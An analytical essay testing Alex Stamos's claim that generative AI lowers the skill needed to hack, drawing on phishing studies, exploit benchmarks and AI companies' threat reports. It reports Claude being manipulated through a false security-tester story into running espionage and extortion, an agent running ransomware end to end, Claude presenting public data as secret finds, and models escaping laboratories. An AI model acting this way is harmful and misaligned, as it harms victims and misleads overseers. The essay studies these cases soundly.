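# Alex Stamos on how generative AI helps attackers and lowers the skill needed to hack

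## Who is Alex Stamos, and what does he say AI will do for attackers?

Alex Stamos is an American computer-security specialist who ran security at Yahoo and then at Facebook, and who lectures at Stanford University. Since 2023 he has argued that generative AI, which writes text and code on request, makes the stages of a computer break-in faster and cheaper. He also expects it to give weak hackers abilities that only a few experts had before. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, quotes him on open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. Once Chinese open-weight models match what the leading American models could do in March 2026, Stamos expects "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" to be as good at finding software flaws as the field's best specialists.

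Stamos tends to switch, without saying so, between AI speeding up people who already know how to hack and AI letting people who don't know how start hacking. A government hacking team that works twice as fast is a different problem from a teenager who can suddenly do that team's work, and evidence of the first may not be good evidence of the second.

### Career and commercial interests

In 2004 Stamos co-founded iSEC Partners, a security consulting firm, where his published research included work on vulnerabilities in Apple's operating system. Yahoo made him its chief security officer in 2014. A year later he took the same job at Facebook, where he helped trace about 3,000 political ads to accounts probably run from Russia. He left for Stanford in 2018 and founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the abuse of online platforms. In early 2021 he set up a consultancy with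 Chris Krebs, the former head of CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defense agency. Their first client was the software maker SolarWinds. Suspected Russian hackers had secretly altered its product to get into government agencies and companies. Stamos therefore has long experience of state actors, the hacking teams that work for governments, and he compares criminals with them when he describes how skilled criminals have become.

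All of his employers since then have had a commercial interest in this subject. SentinelOne, a security company that uses AI to detect attacks, bought the consultancy in late 2023 and hired Stamos. In 2025 he joined Corridor, a start-up that secures the code of teams who program with AI. In September 2026 he became chief information security officer of Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin (Constantin, 2026, *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’*). A month later, Cable and Ramaswami (2026) announced in *Corridor is Joining Cognition* that Corridor was joining the company too, and called the following six to twelve months the most consequential period in the history of cybersecurity.

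Stamos's warning closely matches the case his company makes for its security product. When he joined Cognition, he wrote that attackers would soon run open-weight models at almost no cost, while a school district or a small community bank could not afford the best models for its defense. Constantin reported that Cognition wants to build security tools that most companies can afford. Cognition's *Devin Security* (2026) announces a product that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and offers customers hundreds of millions of dollars in credits. It makes much the same argument as Stamos, that AI makes sophisticated attacks easier and leaves defenders less time.

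This neither refutes nor confirms his claims, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not profit when companies are frightened. In his favor, the same work lets him see attacks up close, and he was interested in the subject before he took these jobs. Earlier in 2023, when he still appeared as a member of the Stanford Internet Observatory, he joined a panel that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recorded as a podcast. One of its topics was the threat from people who misuse large language models, the text-writing systems behind ChatGPT.

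### The steps of a break-in

Security specialists use the military term "kill chain" for the ordered steps of an attack, from studying a target to doing the damage. Stamos went through these steps on KQED radio in April 2026, in *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer*. An invented example shows what the steps involve.

Suppose a ransomware crew, a criminal group that locks or steals data and demands payment, targets a kitchen cabinet maker with 800 employees. The crew starts with reconnaissance, scanning the company's internet addresses, and finds a server to which customers send their drawings. The server runs a common file-transfer program. One member studies that program and finds a vulnerability, a mistake in software that an attacker may be able to use. In this case, a file with a very long name causes the server to treat part of the name as a command.

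To get in through the mistake, someone has to write an exploit, the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into access or control. The exploit has to be precise, because modern computers have protections that make a clumsy attempt fail. The crew delivers its exploit by uploading a file with a doctored name. A small hidden program now runs on the server, contacts a machine that the crew rents, and waits for instructions. Security people call this link command and control. The crew uses it to explore the network, finds an administrator's password in an old file, and moves on to the accounting system and the backups. On a Friday night it copies the payroll records, encrypts everything it can reach, and leaves a demand for two million dollars.

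If the software's developer had already published a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, the cabinet maker was safe from this exploit only if someone there had installed it. If the developer did not know about the mistake or had no fix, the crew held a zero-day, and the cabinet maker had nothing to install. The crew might also have ignored the server and sent the bookkeeper a false invoice that tricked her into typing her password. Patches don't protect against this kind of deception, which is called social engineering.

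Each step of an attack takes its own expertise. A crew with nobody who can write exploits must hire someone who can, buy an exploit or settle for easier targets. Stamos expects AI to lower this skill barrier. AI could help a crew without carrying out the whole attack if it supplied the one step the crew can't manage. But a beginner who gets a vulnerability from an AI model still needs an exploit, and then has to find the way to the backups.

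### The testimony of December 2023

Stamos first stated his view in full on December 12, 2023, to a House subcommittee considering what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA should do about AI. He had been at SentinelOne for about a month. The official record of the hearing is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

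He began with the situation before AI. "We're kind-of losing," he told the members. The companies he worried about had 5,000 or 10,000 employees and did well in their own fields, but had never needed the large security teams of a bank or a defense contractor. They now faced crews such as BlackCat and LockBit, with a level of skill he had seen only in state actors four or five years earlier. He said American companies were paying these groups more than two billion dollars a year. In *Written Statement of Alex Stamos* (2023), submitted beforehand, he put typical large demands at $40 million to $60 million and described crews that texted employees, or threatened to bring in the financial regulator, when a victim tried to bargain.

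Stamos's comparison with state actors is a practitioner's impression. He had helped investigate dozens of attacks over two decades, which is a good basis for judging technique, but he offered no measurements. Companies call consultants like him after a break-in, so he would mostly have seen attackers who succeeded.

ChatGPT had been public for only about a year when Stamos spoke, so the rise in criminal skill he described over the previous four or five years came largely before generative AI. His explanations for it also had little to do with AI. He said the crews put their ransoms back into better tools, practiced all day, and traded code and exploits on forums, while many of their victims kept an old Microsoft network design that the crews had learned to break into. As a remedy, he thought Congress should consider outlawing ransom payments, though he warned that "6 months of carnage" would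 follow while the crews tried to force a reversal. Any test of his thesis about AI therefore has to separate AI's contribution from a trend that was already under way, and more or better attacks in 2025 and 2026 would not be enough evidence on their own.

Stamos then listed four uses that attackers would find for AI, and he was not equally sure of them:

- AI "could help" attackers to sort through the billions of internet-facing services that they already scan, and to exploit new flaws automatically as soon as these become public. Attackers already did this with scripts that people had written, so the gain would lie in speed and in automating the steps they still did by hand.
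- Exploits made by analyzing finished programs would become a regular thing. Here he wrote "will", and pointed to research in which AI had produced stable exploits with very little human guidance.
- Malicious software "could" act without human direction, choosing its own exploits and its own path through a network, even behind an air gap, which means on machines with no connection to the outside.
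- Language models were "already" automating social engineering and ransom negotiations, because they removed the poor English that had held some criminals back.

Only the last described something happening at the time. The other three were forecasts, and he stated the one about exploits most firmly.

When members questioned him, Stamos was most alarmed by the self-directing software. He compared it with Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz. Whoever built Stuxnet had spent heavily on learning the exact layout of the plant's network. Software that could work out the layout after it arrived would not need that preparation, and Stamos feared that it could take down a power grid. Laurel Lee, a Republican from Florida, asked how it would cross an air gap. He answered that ordinary carelessness could let it across. On one theory of Stuxnet, someone had plugged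 a device into a computer at home and then carried it to work. The example is an extreme case of his thesis, because AI would replace the intelligence work behind Stuxnet, which few besides a government could pay for.

Stamos made a similar argument about propaganda. He told the subcommittee that in 2016 the Russians had to fill a building in St. Petersburg with English speakers, but that now "a couple of guys with a graphics card" could produce the same amount of material. This argument is more about the number of people needed than their skill, but it similarly means that a small group can do more.

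Stamos's testimony was also hopeful. He called the coming changes "mostly a good thing" for security because AI would lower the skill barrier for defenders too. At Facebook he had employed a specialist in malicious software and analysts who read Chinese and Russian. He said an insurance company in a member's district could never hire such people, but with AI its ordinary computer staff could do far more than before. His written list of benefits included AI agents that would sort through enormous logs of network activity and watch for alarms around the clock, waking a human when a decision needed checking. AI would also explain in plain English what a suspicious program does, respond to attacks that no fixed rule covered, and warn programmers about insecure code as they typed it. A footnote disclosed that SentinelOne was building a log-sorting product. The warnings for programmers are close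 to the business he later joined at Corridor. Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, sent Stamos further questions about the defensive uses, but he had not replied by the time the committee published its record.

If AI lowers the barrier for both attackers and defenders, the outcome depends on who benefits more and how soon. Stamos thought that defenders "may currently have an advantage", because security companies had put a decade of research into AI. He did not expect that lead to last long against either criminals or state actors. He could imagine AI agents doing all the typing on both sides while "small groups of experienced people" supervised them. Experience would still matter a lot in that scenario. His claim about the 19-year-old in St. Petersburg, who has little experience, is bolder than the one he made to Congress.

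He also told the subcommittee that nobody could stop the technology from spreading. His own students built AI models for their coursework, and he called it misguided to treat a few large American companies as chokepoints for malicious use. He argued that new rules should not hinder defenders, and he has kept to that position. Constantin noted that in June 2026 Stamos was among about 100 security professionals who signed an open letter against a ban on Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on the ground that the ban hurt defenders more than hackers.

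### Hacking and "existential" risk

Stamos discussed AI's dangers with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama in a podcast episode that was out by early April 2026. According to the summary in Persuasion's *Alex Stamos on the Real Threat Posed By AI*, he explained why AI's threats to computer security are "much more dangerous and urgent" than the existential ones. Some researchers fear those existential threats most, namely that AI will escape human control and destroy or permanently cripple humanity. The quoted phrase is the magazine's, and Stamos may have put it more carefully.

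Stamos's claim that hacking is urgent is easier to defend than his claim that it is more dangerous than existential risk. Ransomware crews exist, they have a motive, and companies pay them every week. But his record of ransoms and break-ins does little to support the second claim, which is about the size of the harm. People who put existential risk first do not deny that hacking is the nearer problem, but they think even a small chance of losing everything outweighs it. To answer them, Stamos would have to argue that the chance is negligible, or that work on security reduces it anyway.

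The two kinds of danger have also become harder to separate. Constantin reported that Stamos, in his September 2026 article on joining Cognition, pointed to incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped from American laboratories and attacked other companies and government websites. Someone worried about loss of control would count these as early cases of it, while Stamos took them as a sign of what attackers would soon do with AI. He wrote that AI's safety and security problems in general "can be fixed", and that it was time to get to work "instead of freaking out".

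## How would AI let less skilled hackers do more?

A less skilled hacking group may lack people who can write fluent English, find vulnerabilities, develop exploits, or navigate a large network. Stamos thinks AI helps with all four, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Deceiving people

Phishing never took much technical skill, but the attacker had to write fluently in the victim's language and, to target a specific person, spend time researching them. Stamos told Congress in 2023 that criminals were already using language models to overcome the language barrier and automate their ransom negotiations.

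*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of personalized AI phishing. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. For 3,310 of them, open-weight models running on the researchers' own machines wrote a personal message based on web search results about the recipient. A phishing researcher wrote personal messages to another 100 by hand, taking seven minutes for each. Everyone else got a generic email written by a person or an AI model.

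Of the people who got a personalized email from the AI, 10.0% clicked the link. For generic emails, the rate was 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. The expert did far better than the AI, at 24.2%.

These figures don't quite support Stamos's point. Good AI prose alone did no better than an ordinary human template, though the experiment didn't include a criminal with poor English, who might gain more. Research on the target raised the click rate, and AI also saves the most work on that research. At seven minutes each, the expert would have needed almost ten working weeks to write 3,310 emails. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of the AI's personalization at about three cents per email.

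BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the effect on real victims is probably larger than in the trial, because the models were simple and the university had warned and trained its staff. But the effect could also be smaller, because the university let the trial emails past its spam filter, which a criminal's emails would have to get through.

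In an older experiment, AI and human experts achieved the same click rate in spear phishing, 54%, against 12% for a control group. When a human helped the AI, the rate was 56%. The experiment first appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), and these figures come from the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). It divided only 101 recruits among four groups, so I would put more weight on the German figures.

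More information about the target doesn't always help. In Braunschweig, the people with the most public information about them clicked least on the AI's emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written emails they knew were fake. Each added layer of detail made the emails more convincing by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, but details that were wrong or didn't fit the person's job raised suspicion. A beginner can therefore send thousands of fairly good deceptive emails, but someone who understands the target's workplace would still write better ones. None of these experiments tested ransom negotiation.

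### Finding vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Stamos told KQED's listeners that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had used a Claude Opus model to find a 23-year-old vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Stamos said that American, Chinese and Russian government hackers would have searched exactly that part of the code, and that "all those people missed it."

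Carlini's account confirms most of this. He described the find at the [un]prompted conference, which KQED's computer-generated transcript gives as "Impromptu". Lynch (2026) wrote up the talk in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Carlini used a short script to point Claude Opus 4.6 at one kernel file after another. The bug it found dates from 2003. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8 · torvalds/linux* (2026), Carlini reported it on February 22, 2026, and the patch came out on March 15. But Stamos can't know that every spy agency missed it, since an agency that had found it would have kept quiet.

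Carlini is an experienced researcher, but he told the conference, "I have never found one of these in my life before." He still checked the vulnerability himself before he reported it, and he had several hundred more possible ones he hadn't had time to check. A beginner could run the same script but would struggle to tell a real vulnerability from a false alarm. That obstacle is also shrinking. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) quotes Salvatore Sanfilippo, creator of the database Redis, on models that try to reproduce each finding and discard those they can't reproduce.

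Stamos thinks models caught up with the best human researchers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Carlini's tests roughly fit that date. Two models released shortly before Opus 4.5 found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 found, but Lynch gives no result for Opus 4.5 itself. Linux maintainers noticed a change too. One of them, Willy Tarreau, said the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now got five to ten a day, most of them correct.

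Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks finding vulnerabilities may be the software problem that suits language models best. Vulnerabilities follow patterns, many past examples are public, and a model can test its guesses by running the program.

AI also lets hackers substitute spending on computing for some of the skill they lack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, ran a later Anthropic model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old vulnerability that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other problems. A group that demands millions in ransom can afford such a search more easily than a teenager can.

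### Writing exploits

Stamos said on a podcast in November 2025 that very few groups could write exploits for unknown vulnerabilities before AI. In TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1056 transcript* (2025), he lists the United States and its English-speaking allies, a few European countries, Israel, Russia, China and the best Iranian teams. Most Iranian groups relied on social engineering and guessing passwords. When the host, Leo Laporte, asked whether AI could invent anything or only rehash old exploits, Stamos answered, "It's rehashing, but that's good enough." Different programs often contain the same kinds of mistakes, so a model trained on thousands of old exploits can identify likely places to look in a new program.

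I find this convincing, because attackers often don't need anything new. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real harm comes from vulnerabilities with patches that many users haven't installed. The patch shows attackers where the mistake was. They used to need an expert to work back from the patch to an exploit, but an AI model that can only recombine known techniques may be enough.

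In March 2026 Stamos told Otto that the discovery of vulnerabilities had "gone exponential", but that AI was not yet matching that rate in turning them into exploits that get past the protections in modern processors. Eleven days after the interview appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations. Carlini and colleagues had earlier had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn vulnerabilities in part of the Firefox browser into exploits, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

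Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found nearly the reverse of the pattern Stamos had described. The review combines about fifteen tests, most about writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. Some of these tests switch off the usual protections, but the model also made a big jump on one that leaves them on.

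It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations disclosed was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so the increase may have come from spending rather than a better model. In curl, an open-source code library that many experts had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

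Stamos was speaking before Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI agrees with him that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview added the capability he had said was missing. His KQED interview in April fits Epoch AI's review less well, because he described the leap mainly as an improvement in finding vulnerabilities, where the evidence is weaker.

For unskilled attackers, AI's improvement at writing exploits matters more. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. But they were professional engineers using a model that few outsiders could use.

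### Inside the network

Once inside, an attacker has to make sense of an unfamiliar network. The self-directing software that Stamos feared in 2023 would do this alone, even behind an air gap. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Otto that his new company, Armadin, had built AI agents that break into networks on their own. He said they pursue hundreds of lines of attack at once and read technical manuals faster than any person. Mandia sells this technology, so he has a financial interest in promoting it.

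Epoch AI also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent must find and complete a whole attack on a simulated network. On one of these networks, Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had finished it. So by mid-2026, a model could sometimes work out how to attack such a network by itself, but not reliably.

We can't learn much about air gaps from the tests. A frontier model runs on its maker's servers, which software on a cut-off network can't reach. The software would have to carry a smaller model and run it unnoticed on whatever computers it found. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology says that an attack on industrial machinery takes deep knowledge of the particular plant, which AI alone may not have. Mandia thinks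 agents could learn enough from the documents they find inside. Stamos's fear of a cheap Stuxnet depends on Mandia being right about this.

### Everyone moves up a league

In the November 2025 podcast, Stamos ranked Russia's hackers and feared that with AI "everybody's going to step up to the next league", as English football teams do when they play well. He put the best teams of the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, at the top. He had seen their work when he investigated the SolarWinds break-in. They inserted their own code only while SolarWinds' computers were assembling the product, then restored the original to leave no trace on disk. He placed the less refined teams of the GRU, the military intelligence service, below them, followed by the ransomware crews.

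This claim is more modest than his later one about the 19-year-old in St. Petersburg, who goes straight to the top league. A ransomware crew that moves up one league becomes about as good as the GRU's weaker teams, which are still far below the SVR.

As an example of what moving up one league might involve, suppose another crew targets the same cabinet maker. It has bought a list of stolen passwords, including a sales clerk's. The crew can log in as the clerk, read her email and rent software that encrypts files, but her account doesn't open the accounting system or the backups. To get an administrator's powers, the crew would have to exploit a vulnerability in one of the company's machines. The cabinet maker hasn't installed a patch that came out three weeks ago for one such vulnerability, but no one in the crew can write exploits, even with the patch to work from. Before AI, the crew would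 probably have locked the clerk's own files and asked for a small sum, or sold her password to a more skilled crew.

A model that writes exploits lets the crew do the step it couldn't do before. It also helps with work the crew could already do, but badly, such as understanding the accounting software or negotiating in English. The crew didn't need AI to get in, because it had the password. Someone still has to notice when the exploit fails or an alarm goes off, and collect the money.

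### Who gains most?

Besides the faster experts and newly competent novices whom Stamos tends to run together, the league comparison brings in middling groups that become good.

The best-supported claim is that AI makes experts faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, reported that frontier models did a year's worth of trial break-ins in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. Attackers with similar skills and models could presumably save as much time.

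The jump in exploit writing makes the claim about middling groups plausible, but I know of no experiment that has tested it on a working criminal group. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper, argues that computing power gives adversaries an advantage because it improves a model's results on complex attacks. If so, groups with more money to spend on computing power will gain more from AI.

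In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that computers had separated skill, which is what a person has learned to do, from ability, which is what the person can get done with the tools at hand. Young hackers who ran other people's tools without understanding them already had more ability than skill, and Schneier argued that AI is widening that gap. He also worries that people who get an ability from a machine skip the training that would have taught them ethics. Doctors, for example, know how to poison someone, but they also learn ethics during their long training.

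Schneier concedes that skilled people still get better results from AI tools. Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security told Communications of the ACM that novices get the more noticeable advantage because they start from nothing. Both can be right, since novices can improve the most and still be weaker attackers.

In February 2024, the Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* examined how much AI helps different types of hacker at each phase of an attack. Kearns, Jones and colleagues studied six years of data from hacking contests at Carnegie Mellon University for *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026) and concluded that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. In 2026, the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. These findings support Schneier's distinction, although a contest puzzle is much tidier than a company's network.

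RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a stricter test that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) recall in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI made no statistically significant difference, and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with its help. A trial of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a change close to the size Stamos expects.

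Sperisen and colleagues then compared AI agents with humans, and concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. This is surely partly because the models had improved, but I suspect the bigger reason is that an agent carries out the steps itself. In the earlier trial, a person had to understand the AI's advice and act on it, which takes skill that novices lack.

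## What does he take from AI companies' reports on hackers using their models?

Frontier models usually run on their makers' servers, so OpenAI or Anthropic can see what a hacker asks a model to do. Both companies publish threat-intelligence reports on how attackers have used their products. Stamos cites these reports as evidence that attackers already use AI throughout a break-in.

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* gives examples of how a company catches such people. Investigators searching by hand found a Chinese hacker attacking Vietnamese networks. An automated tool that analyzes how people use Claude found a Russian-speaking malware author. Automatic checks banned two North Korean accounts before their owners had typed anything, because they were using internet addresses and domains already linked to North Korean hacking. After such cases, Anthropic bans any remaining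 accounts, improves its filters and often shares technical details with other companies.

Stamos told TWiT on November 2, 2025 that the AI companies had taken the idea for these reports from the quarterly reports of the big social media companies. One of those companies was Facebook, his former employer. But the two kinds of company see different parts of an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, points out that a social media site usually discovers a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating. An AI company may see the same campaign being prepared and then lose sight of it. Similarly, if a hacker only asks for code and uses it elsewhere, the company may never learn whether it worked. If the model carries out the attack itself, the company can see much more of it.

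### From phishing to whole break-ins

In the same podcast Stamos said that the reports had always described targeted phishing and spam, but had changed in the previous six months. Attackers, he said, were now using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to automate every step of the kill chain, including making tools and exploits. In April 2026 he made a more modest claim to KQED, that attackers were using AI to make tasks that had been limited by human effort "faster and cheaper."

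The August 2025 report does contain a case like the one he described. A hacker in Vietnam used Claude for nine months on tasks in 12 of the 14 categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped crack passwords and worked on exploits for the Linux kernel. The hacker appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers and government databases. But the hacker already knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases well, and used Claude as an assistant.

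Reports on notable cases don't show what most attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the best source for that. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to sort the activity into MITRE's 14 categories. Together, these attackers used AI in all 14. But 67% used it to develop malicious software, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Stamos was right that attackers had used AI at every step, but most of the attackers in this study used it to prepare.

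The study also makes the change look more gradual than he suggested. Between the first and second halves of the year, phishing fell by 8.6% and searching for user accounts inside networks rose by 8.9%. Both shifts fit what he described, but the most common techniques hardly changed. If there was a sharp break, it may have come before March 2025, when the data begin.

Anthropic also gave each attacker a risk score, which adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Someone who builds working malicious software can therefore score highly without a known victim. The share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

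An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. If skill still determined who could do dangerous things with AI, the correlation should have been stronger. But Anthropic's own staff and software produced both ratings, and neither rating measures whether an attack succeeded.

### Criminals

In the August 2025 report's main case, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organizations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it.

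The demands ran from $75,000 to around $500,000, far below the $40 million to $60 million that Stamos had called typical of large demands in 2023. Anthropic doesn't say how much anyone paid. The attacker looks like a small operator targeting many victims, and Anthropic argues that one person can now have the impact of a criminal team.

That criminal was probably not a beginner. They gave Claude a standing file of instructions, and Anthropic's simulated version of it includes methods for attacking passwords and a seven-step checklist for each new network. Writing such a file requires knowing a good deal about how to break into networks.

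A second case fits Stamos's argument about skill better. A seller based in Britain offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption, or the code that hid the ransomware from security software, without Claude. Buyers still had to get into a network before they could use the ransomware, and Anthropic names no victims.

Others have since claimed more about these cases than the report supports. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, he said that relatively unsophisticated criminals had begun hacking this way "profitably". His source was the August 2025 report, which gives the seller's prices but no sales figures.

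By 2026, the criminals were having the model do more of the work. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One used AI-assisted software to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one attack, the hackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

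Anthropic thinks the operators very often didn't understand the networks they were in and left the details to the AI. This is better evidence for Stamos's view than the 2025 extortion case, because understanding an unfamiliar network is a skill that separates good crews from poor ones. The operator with the Android apps, though, carelessly exposed one of his server addresses and several of his access tokens.

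Sysdig, a cloud-security company, reported a more extreme case in July 2026. It calls JadePuffer the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. The attack began with a known vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to the podcast Smashing Security, a patch had been available for at least a year. The AI agent stole passwords and moved to the victim's main database. When its attempt to create a hidden administrator account failed, it found and corrected the error in about 31 seconds. It then encrypted the data and deleted the originals.

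The agent also made two mistakes that ruined the extortion. It never sent the decryption key to the criminals, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying. Its ransom note also gave a sample bitcoin address copied from documentation, so the money wouldn't have reached the attackers. A moderately competent ransomware crew would have tested both. The agent could do the technical work of a break-in, but whoever launched it still needed to know how extortion works, or at least check the note. Expel, a security company, takes a calmer view of the case in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), though it agrees that such attacks sound scary.

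Some teenagers in Japan may be the closest real examples of Stamos's 19-year-old in St. Petersburg. Smashing Security's host, Graham Cluley, described the arrest of a 15-year-old whom police suspect of cancelling 46,812 subscriptions to an anime streaming service in under four hours. He had reportedly built his tool with ChatGPT. Police had earlier arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of 7.25 million records from a chain of internet cafés. But Cluley's guest, Zoë Rose, pointed out that they got caught. The 15-year-old had also been teaching himself about computers since primary school, and cancelling subscriptions takes far less skill than expert work on vulnerabilities.

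In April 2026, Stamos told KQED that financially motivated attackers had become extremely sophisticated, but he was careful about the cause, saying only that this was "possibly with the help of AI."

### State actors

Eleven days after Stamos's podcast, Anthropic published its best-known case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company is highly confident that the group behind the campaign worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

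The attackers built a system that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep.

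The percentage measures how much work Claude did and is weak evidence of how much expertise the humans needed. Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and building the system took skill. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could "potentially" run similar attacks, but this campaign mostly shows experts doing more with fewer people.

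Stamos told KQED that the companies' reports showed "advanced threat actors" automating how they explore networks, break in and set up control channels. That description fits the November campaign, although he didn't name it.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on Russian spies whom it connects with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR team behind the SolarWinds break-in. The spies targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them linked to Ukraine or military drones. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognize a tool, because the attackers had to build another. These spies were already among the most skilled hackers, so they hardly needed AI to lower the skill barrier, but it saved them a lot of work rewriting detected malware.

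If Stamos is right that very few state teams could make zero-days before AI, new groups should now be joining them. In June 2026 there was little public evidence of this. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) told Congress that the Google threat-intelligence group she heads had confirmed only one zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google and the software's maker got the flaw patched first. Joyce expected that other such exploits were already in use, and inferred that governments were doing significant research of this kind. A North Korean team, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze exploits and add to its collection of them.

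Anthropic's September report added two cases. The first is an espionage operation in Changsha, China, with two undergraduates among its members. Their AI agents took apart the software of security products, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in a lab. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Even with that experience, a group like this probably could not have searched on that scale before AI without a government's resources.

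In the other, a single French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress and became an administrator on at least four sites without a password. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. It presents the case as a low-level hacktivist reaching the standard of an advanced hacking group. But it doesn't say what the activist could do before using Claude, so we can't measure how much difference Claude made.

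North Korea is the clearest example of a state replacing training with AI, though in fraud rather than hacking. The August 2025 report describes North Koreans who held remote programming jobs at Western companies to earn money for the regime. Earlier workers had trained for years at elite universities, but these seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. Their employers were still satisfied with them. Programming for an employer is easier than attacking one, but the case shows that AI can let people do skilled work without having the skill.

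### What the companies can't see, and what critics say

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Stamos told TWiT that hackers would mostly use open-source tools for AI-assisted coding, and that people had already shared models built to write exploits. One reason, he told KQED, is that using a frontier model leaves logs on the company's servers, which the police can obtain. By his argument, the reports miss the most cautious attackers, and perhaps most of the activity that worries him.

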